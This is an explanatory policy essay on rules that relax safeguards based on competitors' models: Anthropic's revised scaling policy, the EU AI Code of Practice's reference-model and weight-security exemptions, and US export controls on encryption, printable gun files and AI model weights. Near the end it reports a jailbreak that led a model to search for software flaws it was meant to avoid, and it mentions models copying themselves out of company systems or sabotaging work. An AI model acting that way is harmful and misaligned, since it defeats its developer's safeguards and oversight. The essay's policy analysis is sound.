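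The pause in releases somewhat supports Karnofsky's side, because Anthropic held back models after giving up its general promise to pause. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, and competitors cannot rely on it when deciding whether to hold back too.

### Baseline drift or an open admission?

The rewrite was not baseline drift in the strict sense, because in February Anthropic did not use the risk from other companies' models to justify the risk from its own. Anthropic has also kept its ASL-3 protections independent of what competitors do.

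Karnofsky is right that the policy always allowed for other developers' behaviour, and version 3.0 makes this much plainer. But the conditions for loosening the rules have become much broader. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen them only if a global catastrophe was impending. In 2024, it could do so only if a competitor had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. In 2026, it gave up the commitment because such a competitor might appear.

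Both changes made it easier to proceed with weaker safeguards, and none of the four updates since February has restored the commitment to pause. So far the rule has moved like a ratchet, and it now leaves more room for baseline drift in future decisions. Unlike the publication of weights, this change is reversible. Anthropic's board could restore the commitment after consulting the trust, and the appendix suggests that strong evidence of competitors' safety would make that more likely.

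## The European Code of Practice and its reference models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets two of a developer's obligations by comparing its model with others. The Code requires less outside scrutiny of a model that is about as safe as an accepted reference model. It also does not require a developer to secure a model's weights once someone has published the weights of a more capable model.

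Independent experts wrote the Code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and it came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

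Both comparisons are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Signatories must always assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

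### What counts as a reference model

A company makes the comparison separately for each risk. The reference model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025, or it must have completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The company must also know the reference model well, including its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

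These conditions keep careless competitors out of the baseline, unlike the company clauses that let a developer's safeguards follow a competitor's. A company normally knows too little about a rival's closed model to use it as a reference. It also cannot use a recent model if that model's developer never sent the AI Office a report.

To count as "similarly safe or safer", a new model must not raise any materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. The company must allow a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know. But it may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk, and this allowance could let drift start.

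If a model qualifies, the company does not have to get independent outside evaluators to test it before release, give such evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report.

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models to explain the purpose of reference models. If a company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do on those two. The baseline doesn't drift in this case because the company is comparing weaker models with a stronger one. The risk of drift comes when each new model is slightly stronger than the last.

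### A chain of three models

In an invented example, a company fully assesses model A, which scores 60 on a biology benchmark, and a rise of up to 3 points would not materially increase the risk. Model B scores 62, so the company accepts it by comparison with A. Model C scores 64, which is 2 points above B but 4 above A, so it qualifies only if the company can use B, rather than A, as its reference. If every accepted model could be the reference for the next, ten rises of 3 points each could take the score from 60 to 90 without any outside evaluator having tested the ten new models.

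The Code does not expressly say whether B can be a reference model. B still goes through the risk assessment before release, with some parts waived, so a company could argue that B has met all of the Code's requirements. But if a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for any model that relied on it. This implies that B has not had the full assessment and so cannot be a reference model. Excluding B also fits the Code's instruction to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

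On the stricter reading, C needs its own full assessment. It becomes a reference at 64, raising the baseline by 4 points, only after the company has judged its risks acceptable, normally with outside evaluators involved.

Models released before 10 July 2025 are an exception and need no assessment under the Code. This exception resembles an anchored baseline because its date is fixed. It will be of little use to developers of leading models, which have improved so much since then, but developers of small, cheap models could rely on it for longer.

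The reference rule can drift, but it is not a ratchet, because a model can lose its lighter treatment. If A turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference for B or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. If the company publishes B's weights in the meantime, it cannot recall the model, even if it later finishes the assessment.

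### The day a security duty ends

Commitment 6 of the Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. A closed model that equals the best open-weight model is therefore not exempt.

The table follows an invented closed model released on 1 January, with scores on a general index of ability.

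| Date | Closed model | Best open-weight model | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 150 | 140 | Applies |
| 1 May | 150 | 150 | Applies, because the two are equal |
| 10 June | 150 | 153 | Ends |
| 1 August | 156, after an upgrade | 153 | Applies to the upgraded version only |

The duty ends on 10 June even though the company has done nothing, and even if the developer that published the stronger model has not signed the Code. The upgrade in August does not restore the duty for the old version, because the Code compares individual model versions.

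This exemption is a ratchet because nobody can take back the weights published on 10 June, so the old version never regains its protection. However, using the exemption does not raise the baseline for later decisions, as releases approved under a marginal test can. If someone steals an exempt model, the most capable model available to wrongdoers is still the open-weight one.

That holds only if the company compares the right abilities, and the Code does not specify which ones must be inferior. A closed model could be weaker overall but better at biology, so its theft would raise the baseline for biological weapons. The AI Office could close this gap by requiring an exempt model to be inferior in every dangerous ability.

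### Whether weaker weights need guarding

Samwald and colleagues give no reason for the exemption, but their reasoning is probably that securing a model's weights protects little when the weights of a more capable model are already public. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in its security rule, and US export rules have used a similar test.

The exemption also saves companies a lot of work. Without it, signatories must protect their weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Campos thinks protecting against insiders is much harder than protecting against outsiders, because a company has to assume that any employee may be compromised.

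The argument is strong for theft but weaker for the rest of Commitment 6, which also covers models that copy themselves out of a company's systems or sabotage its work. These are loss-of-control risks, which add up across models. An exemption limited to theft would fit the argument better.

A leading company would probably gain little from the exemption. It must still secure its newest model, and the same networks and staff checks often protect its older ones. The exemption matters more to a company whose best model is less capable than open-weight models.

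### The duty to judge whether risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Neither the reference rule nor the security exemption waives this requirement. Even if B could serve as C's reference, the company would have to judge C's risks acceptable before releasing it. If the theft of an exempt model would pose an unacceptable risk, the company has to reduce that risk before going ahead.

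The protection depends on how the company defines "acceptable", and the Code largely leaves the criteria to the company. The Code also sets no baseline. For instance, it describes the risk from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" but does not specify whether the comparison is with a world without AI or with the models people already have. A company could reintroduce a moving baseline by treating any help that open-weight models already give as acceptable.

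That is harder because a company must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four main risks, including at least one level that its model has not reached. A model's score doesn't fall when a competitor releases a better one, so a company that wanted to loosen its criteria would have to change the levels. It must record any such change to its framework, with the reasons, and give the AI Office the new version.

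Commitment 4 has two other limits. Each company judges its own models, so nobody has to add up the risk from all developers. And if a model's risk turns out to be unacceptable, the remedies include withdrawing or recalling it, which does not work once its weights are public.

### A category that moves with the best models

These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act also defines by comparison, as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, an ability that once brought a model under the chapter might no longer do so, even if it remains dangerous.

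The Act also sets a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the people who led the drafting say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to be covered, and warn that the threshold may soon become unsuitable. Campos reports that they had publicly suggested raising it to 10²⁶.

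Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 would have fallen below the higher threshold and that Moonshot's similarly capable Kimi K2.5 falls below even the current one. Raising the threshold would spare the AI Office some work on less advanced models. But as training becomes more efficient, increasingly capable models will fall below even an unchanged threshold.

### How companies use the two rules

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) repeats both rules. It is not in force at any company, though it could pass for a company's policy because METR wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. It is in the public domain, so companies are free to copy it. In a revision that November, METR kept both rules but added that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

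The template also changes the security exemption, probably by accident. It requires security for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Suppose two open-weight models score 40 and 80, and a closed model scores 60. The Code exempts the closed model because it is inferior to the stronger open-weight model. The template, read literally, requires security for it because it is not inferior to the weaker one. A company that copied this sentence would promise far more than the Code requires.

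Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a signatory has used either rule. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has described how its practices align with the Code. But a company has to justify its choice of reference model only in its report to the AI Office, and the reference rule removes the duty to publish a summary of that report. The Code does not specifically require the report to justify a security exemption, though the AI Office can ask for evidence of a company's key decisions.

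### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office has been able to check such decisions since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with it, so the Office may still question a company that relies on an exemption.

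The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its capacity for technical checks is limited, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

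In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret the part of the Code on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. Its methods could also help settle whether B can be a reference for C. One is to examine a provision's wording, context and purpose, which here favour the stricter reading. Another is to weigh proportionality, which gives a company its best argument for the looser reading, since a full assessment may seem excessive for a very small improvement. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the Code's application consistent, and the Office could raise the question there before a long chain of models develops.

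## Export controls after publication: encryption code and printable gun files

Under the European Code, a company may stop securing a closed model once someone has published the weights of a more capable one. US export controls have an older and broader rule. They do not cover unclassified technical information that anyone can freely obtain, even if it would be useful to a foreign army. US officials have twice made exceptions, for encryption software in 1996 and for printable gun files in 2020, although copies of both had already spread around the world.

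Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls most weapons. Commerce's exemption for published information also matters for AI model weights.

### What counts as published

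As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software from the Commerce Department's export controls once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It counts as published if someone posts it on a public website, places it in an open library, presents it at an open conference, or submits it in a manuscript to a journal that may publish it. A doctoral thesis on a controlled technology is exempt if the university library makes it readily available, but not if the only copy is in a department's filing cabinet.

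This exemption goes further than a marginal test with a moving baseline, which can still block a release that adds too much. Under Commerce's rule, publishing information ends the control no matter how much the release adds, even if the information was secret the day before.

Some commenters objected when Commerce revised the definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One pointed out that a person could apparently release technology from control just by publishing it. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the website might be obscure and the posting brief. The bureau confirmed in reply that published technology is not subject to its regulations.

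### Who may publish, and with whose permission

A person does not need the Commerce Department's permission to publish unclassified dual-use technology, but other obligations still apply. In its FAQ, the Bureau of Industry and Security told researchers that they could export a paper even if releasing it broke an agreement with a government sponsor, but that the sponsor could still enforce the agreement.

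The law is less clear when someone publishes another person's technology without permission. The bureau agreed in 2016 that its definition did not address this case and left it to other laws. Under the definition alone, a thief could commit a crime by posting the technology and still end the export control for everyone else. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* gives its staff a more cautious reading, that only a person free of restrictions, such as a non-disclosure agreement, can make the information publicly available.

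The State Department takes a stricter view of weapons information. It exempts information in the "public domain", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* defines by listing channels such as bookshops, libraries, patents and conferences in the United States. One item, the only one that mentions approval, covers public release in any form if the responsible government agency has approved it first.

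The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to require approval for every release and to state that data published without approval remained controlled. Anyone who knowingly passed on such data would also break the rules. The department described the approval requirement as a clearer statement of existing law, but 30 commenters opposed it in replies to Commerce's parallel proposal. The paragraph of the regulations meant for the requirement was still blank in February 2026, so the department's view of unauthorised releases rests on its interpretation of the older text.

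Forty-two countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology and software in the public domain, and members implement the lists through their own laws. Global Affairs Canada's 2024 guide repeats the exemption for technology.

| | Commerce's dual-use rules | State's arms rules | Wassenaar's dual-use list |
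|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt information | Anything unclassified that the public can get and pass on freely | Information published through listed channels | Technology and software in the public domain |
| Government permission to publish | Not needed | Always needed, in the department's view | Left to each country |
| Effect of publishing without permission | Control ends, but other laws may apply | Control continues, in the department's view | Left to each country |
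| Exempt research | Results that researchers intend to publish, wherever they work | Ordinarily published research at accredited US universities | Basic scientific research |

### Research that is not yet public

The exemption for fundamental research comes from a dispute over Soviet access to American science. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that much US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open research. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), therefore made it policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to classify it, and they were to make that decision before awarding the grant.

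Commerce applies this policy to research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. The exemption covers information but not materials. In one of the bureau's examples, American and British universities studying the Marburg virus can exchange methods and results freely, but they need a licence to send samples to Britain. The bureau also tells researchers that they may discuss unpublished results with a Chinese visitor, but should assume that someone will debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

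Because the research exemption exists to protect open science, it puts an extra burden on researchers who are cautious about what they publish. If a scientist leaves a dangerous method out of a paper for security reasons, the omitted method becomes subject to export control. The scientist may then need a licence to send it to a colleague abroad, although publishing the whole method would have required none.

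### When foreign companies already sell the item

US officials can also lift a control on an unpublished item if foreign suppliers already sell it, a principle called foreign availability. Under Part 768 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which covers national-security controls, the foreign item must be available in fact, comparable in quality, and plentiful enough to make the US control ineffective. The president can keep the control anyway if lifting it would harm national security.

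Officials who apply this principle, like a developer with a moving baseline, treat other suppliers' behaviour as a reason to relax their own rules. But they must first examine the quality and quantity of the foreign supply, and they can reimpose a control if that supply ends. They can also try to reduce the supply. When firearms exporters argued that Chinese and Russian sellers would replace them, Commerce acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) that many guns were available worldwide, but answered that it worked with other governments on common controls. The same rule repealed most of Commerce's 2024 restrictions on gun exports, mainly because of their cost to American business.

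### PGP and the book that could cross the border

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. At the time, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case without charges in January 1996.

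Printed matter was easier to export. In 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, as European volunteers did in 1997 with thousands of printed pages of PGP 5.0.

In an earlier case, the State Department had let Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* be exported freely but required a licence for a floppy disk containing source code from the book. The engineer Phil Karn challenged the decision and lost in a federal district court in 1996. A note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still exempts printed encryption source code but keeps electronic copies under control.

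PGP therefore could not be recalled after publication, but the government kept trying to control encryption exports. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's general exemption for publicly available software would have freed any encryption program on a public website, so the department excluded encryption software from it. Clinton also set aside the foreign-availability rules for encryption, arguing that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

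The government still had something to protect, because companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, while a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one of the 40-bit keys used by Netscape's web browser in eight days by trying possible keys on idle computers.

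PGP was a poor substitute for strong encryption built into a browser. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar tested it on 12 people, and only a third could sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes. A foreign intelligence service could use PGP easily enough, but the export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

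Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking. After regulation of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, she ruled against that department's licensing system too.

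In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that they faced no firm deadline for deciding appeals, and that no court could review their refusals. The government could have met some of these objections by improving its procedures, so the decision did not establish that encryption was beyond legal control.

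In September 1999 the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules.

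The courts put pressure on the government, but for a reason unrelated to baselines. Bernstein argued that he had a right to publish, and his argument would have been just as strong if no encryption program had ever left the United States.

### Why the government relented

By 1999 American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption to protect their customers. Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries that year, and at least 167 of them used strong encryption. Many members of Congress supported a bill to relax the export controls.

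The White House announced a new encryption export policy on 16 September 1999, and the Commerce Department put it into effect in January 2000. Companies could now export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. People could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

Commercial demand and foreign supply explain the government's decision better than publication alone. The government also freed commercial products whose code nobody had published, and by then PGP had been abroad for eight years. The court cases probably made the old policy harder to keep. The causes are hard to separate completely, since the announcement came four months after the *Bernstein* ruling and publication had helped foreign developers.

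The change loosened control over published encryption but did not end it at once. A year later, Commerce still excluded controlled encryption software from the general exemption, according to *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) by COGR, an association of research universities. Today section 742.15 of the regulations releases published encryption source code from control, and developers must notify the government only if their code uses non-standard cryptography. This is still stricter than the Wassenaar text requires, because that text exempts public-domain software without an exception for encryption.

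### Printable guns, from the first posting to the settlement

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could 3D-print almost entirely from plastic. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the company to remove them while the department decided whether they were controlled weapons data. Defense Distributed complied, but copies were already on other websites.

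The department treated posting the files as an export because foreigners could download them. In its view, Defense Distributed could not rely on the public-domain exemption because it had not obtained approval for the release. The company sued in 2015, arguing that the department's position violated its rights to free speech and to bear arms.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to let the company post its files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the company could still publish later if it won, but that any files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever, even if it lost. The judges treated this irreversibility as a reason to keep the export control, even though the Liberator files were already online.

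In June 2018 the State Department settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the company publish its files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. Several states sued to stop this, and on 31 July, days after the company had put files back online, Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the government's permission. The government and the company could point out that copies were already in circulation. Lasnik answered that open posting was not harmless just because a determined searcher could find a file in an obscure corner of the internet. The same objection applies to an AI company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's model is available. In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the department had acted unlawfully because it gave no reasoned explanation for reversing its earlier judgement that the files were dangerous.

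### The rule that kept gun files under control

In January 2020 the government moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) set out the new controls. Under Commerce's exemption for published material, as it appeared in the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone could have exempted a gun file from control by posting it. Commerce therefore added paragraph (c) to section 734.7 to exclude such files, just as it had excluded encryption software when it took over encryption in 1996.

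Paragraph (c) covers software and technology for producing a firearm or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism). It applies to files that are posted online and "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment. These files stay under Commerce's control even though anyone can download them.

The states sued again, and a court kept the files on the State Department's list for another year. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021, after deciding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing which weapons were on the list. Control of the files passed to the Commerce Department on 26 May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

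In 2024 Commerce extended paragraph (c) to new categories it had created for certain firearms. In 2025 it repealed most of the other gun restrictions it had introduced in 2024, but it did not amend Part 734, and paragraph (c) was still in force in August 2026.

An executive agency, not Congress, made these decisions and could reverse them. But they show that a government can keep information under legal control after losing physical control of the copies.

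### What the control still achieves

Posting a covered file for the world to download generally requires a licence, because the Commerce Department requires authorisation for most firearms exports to most countries, including Canada. Wilfully breaking the export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An American company therefore cannot easily run an open global library of gun files. When Defense Distributed reopened its library in 2020, it charged users and screened them to keep out people abroad.

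The control also covers designs that nobody has posted yet. The surviving copies of the Liberator only let people make a crude single-shot pistol, so keeping a better design off open websites could still prevent harm. Exempting all printable guns because the Liberator was already online would lose this benefit.

The wording leaves gaps, however. A drawing that someone must first convert into machine instructions may not be "ready for insertion", and the exemption for printed matter covers a printed book of gun plans. Export controls also do not restrict what Americans share only with one another inside the United States, and if someone then unlawfully sends a copy abroad, it is hard to trace.

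A larger gap is that US law gives the Commerce Department little power over designs that foreigners create and publish abroad. In 2020, for example, a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun meant for people in countries where firearms and regulated gun parts are hard to buy. An American rule can keep the most convenient websites from distributing such plans, but only other governments can act against the people who first publish them.

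## Export controls on AI model weights

US officials made exceptions to the principle that publication ends export control when they kept controls on published encryption code and gun files. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule applied the principle to AI by exempting all published weights, and extended it by also exempting closed models that ranked below the best published one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but in June 2026 it restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for a few weeks.

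### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The bureau used training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10²⁶ because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

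Companies needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would normally refuse one. Companies based in the United States and 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were exempt if they met security requirements and kept the weights out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology.

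The rule did not restrict access to a closed model through its developer's service. A Brazilian company could keep using an American model, but the bureau would normally refuse the developer a licence to send the company the weights. The bureau worried about leaks because a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

### Why published weights were exempt

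The new control relied on Commerce's general definition of published information, so a developer could remove the control from a model's weights by posting them for anyone to download. The White House (2025) stressed that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights. Even the security conditions for data centres exempted "intentional publication", according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

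The bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the best translation applications on them. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models' risks for themselves. The best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

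The exemption carried little risk in January 2025, because no open-weight model had yet crossed the threshold. That would have changed with the first one to do so. The bureau promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the exemption had no upper limit. To stop a dangerous release, officials would have had to amend the rule beforehand, as they did for gun files.

People who want tighter controls can object that the rule was stricter about the less dangerous act. A developer would probably have been refused permission to send its weights to one well-guarded data centre in Brazil, but it needed no permission to publish them for anyone in the world to download.

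People who want looser controls can object that the rule held back American companies while Chinese developers offered open weights to the same customers. Controlling open weights as well would have answered the first objection, but it would have harmed the research and small businesses the bureau wanted to protect. It would also have done little about models foreign developers had already published.

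### What one open release would have freed

Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model itself leaves control at once. So do closed models that other companies make by training it further, within a limit. The limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ extra operations or a quarter of the number described below, whichever is higher. (The bureau's explanation gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the rule itself gives the higher figure.)

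The release can then exempt closed models that have no connection with it from the controls. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother stealing a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download. The rule therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. Under the rule, this threshold "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that companies could rely on it.

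That sentence makes the exclusion a ratchet. The table tracks three hypothetical closed models, trained with 1.2, 2 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The second column gives the threshold at which control begins, in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Event | Control begins at | Model A (1.2) | Model B (2) | Model C (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model above the threshold | 1 | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
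| An open-weight model appears that would take 1.5 to match | 1.5 | Free | Controlled | Controlled |
| A second appears that would take 3 to match | 3 | Free | Free | Controlled |
| A new method halves the cost of matching the second | 3 | Free | Free | Controlled |
| A third appears that would take 6 to match | 6 | Free | Free | Free |

By the end, the rule controls none of the three models, although the government has not decided that any of them is safe to export. The open-weight developers could all be foreign, so a Chinese company could remove this control from American closed models by publishing the weights of its own models.

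Under the rule, a company could have classified its own model only by relying on official guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Without either, it would have had to ask the bureau. Officials could therefore have delayed the lifting of controls on a model, but the rule did not let them keep the controls in place on the grounds that the model was dangerous.

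The allowance for further training, which is a quarter of the threshold, also grows. Once the threshold reaches 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance is 7.5 × 10²⁵, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimate. A company could put that much extra training into an open-weight model, keep the result private and export it without a licence.

### Counting operations instead of comparing ability

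In explaining the rule, the bureau promises to exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, which suggests a comparison of ability. The rule's text instead compares the number of operations used in training, so a model could be exempt under one test but not the other.

A closed developer with better secret methods can train a more capable model with the same amount of computation. If model B used such methods, it could be more capable than the second open-weight model in the table and still fall outside the controls, because it took only 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The bureau knew about this advantage, since it cited closed developers' private advances to explain why their models were ahead.

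Efficient open-weight models create the opposite problem. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If other developers could match it with as little compute using published methods, its release would not lift controls on any closed model above the threshold. For example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would remain controlled even if it was weaker than Kimi.

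The ratchet in the table therefore turns only when an open-weight model is both very capable and expensive to match. If models had been compared by ability, it would have turned much faster. A new closed model might then have been released from export controls after about four months, the average time by which open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in early 2026.

Even if the ratchet had never moved, more efficient training would have weakened the control, as it does the European threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

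### A withdrawn rule that stayed on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the bureau announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau said that a notice in the Federal Register would formalize the withdrawal.

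More than a year later, on 8 June 2026, the licence requirement still appeared in *Regional stability*, part of the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code of Federal Regulations. AGORA marks the rule as defunct, which describes how the rule is applied in practice better than it describes the text of the regulations.

By then the bureau was preparing a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House budget office on 26 February. The bureau had said in its published agenda for 2025 that it intended to rescind "portions" of the Biden rule, so the control on weights could survive. It is unclear whether the bureau has since issued the new rule and how the rule treats weights.

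The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes three measures on chip export controls in the Senate's 2026 defence bill. They would write into law limits on selling advanced chips to adversaries, give allied countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to match US restrictions, and act against smuggling. As described in the newsletter, none of them concerns model weights.

### Distillation as an export question

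The 2025 rule addressed distillation in a technical note on how to count operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the closed model's training operations to the count. Suppose a company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a fifth of them on the outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The total would be at least 2.5 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold.

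The note closed a loophole for companies that keep their distilled models private. It did not affect companies that publish them, because published weights were exempt however the developer had made them. The rule also did not restrict access through a developer's service, so it did not stop anyone from collecting a model's outputs. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Using a service in this way does not export any weights, so a government that wanted to treat it as an export would have to control access or outputs.

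### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, when it was already offering selected organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for foreign nationals, including its own employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were citizens, so it cut off everyone.

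The government feared that hostile users would get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that tricked Fable into searching for software flaws it was supposed to leave alone. Anthropic responded with an argument from marginal risk, saying that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. It also argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to all developers would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as Fortune (2026) reported.

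The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

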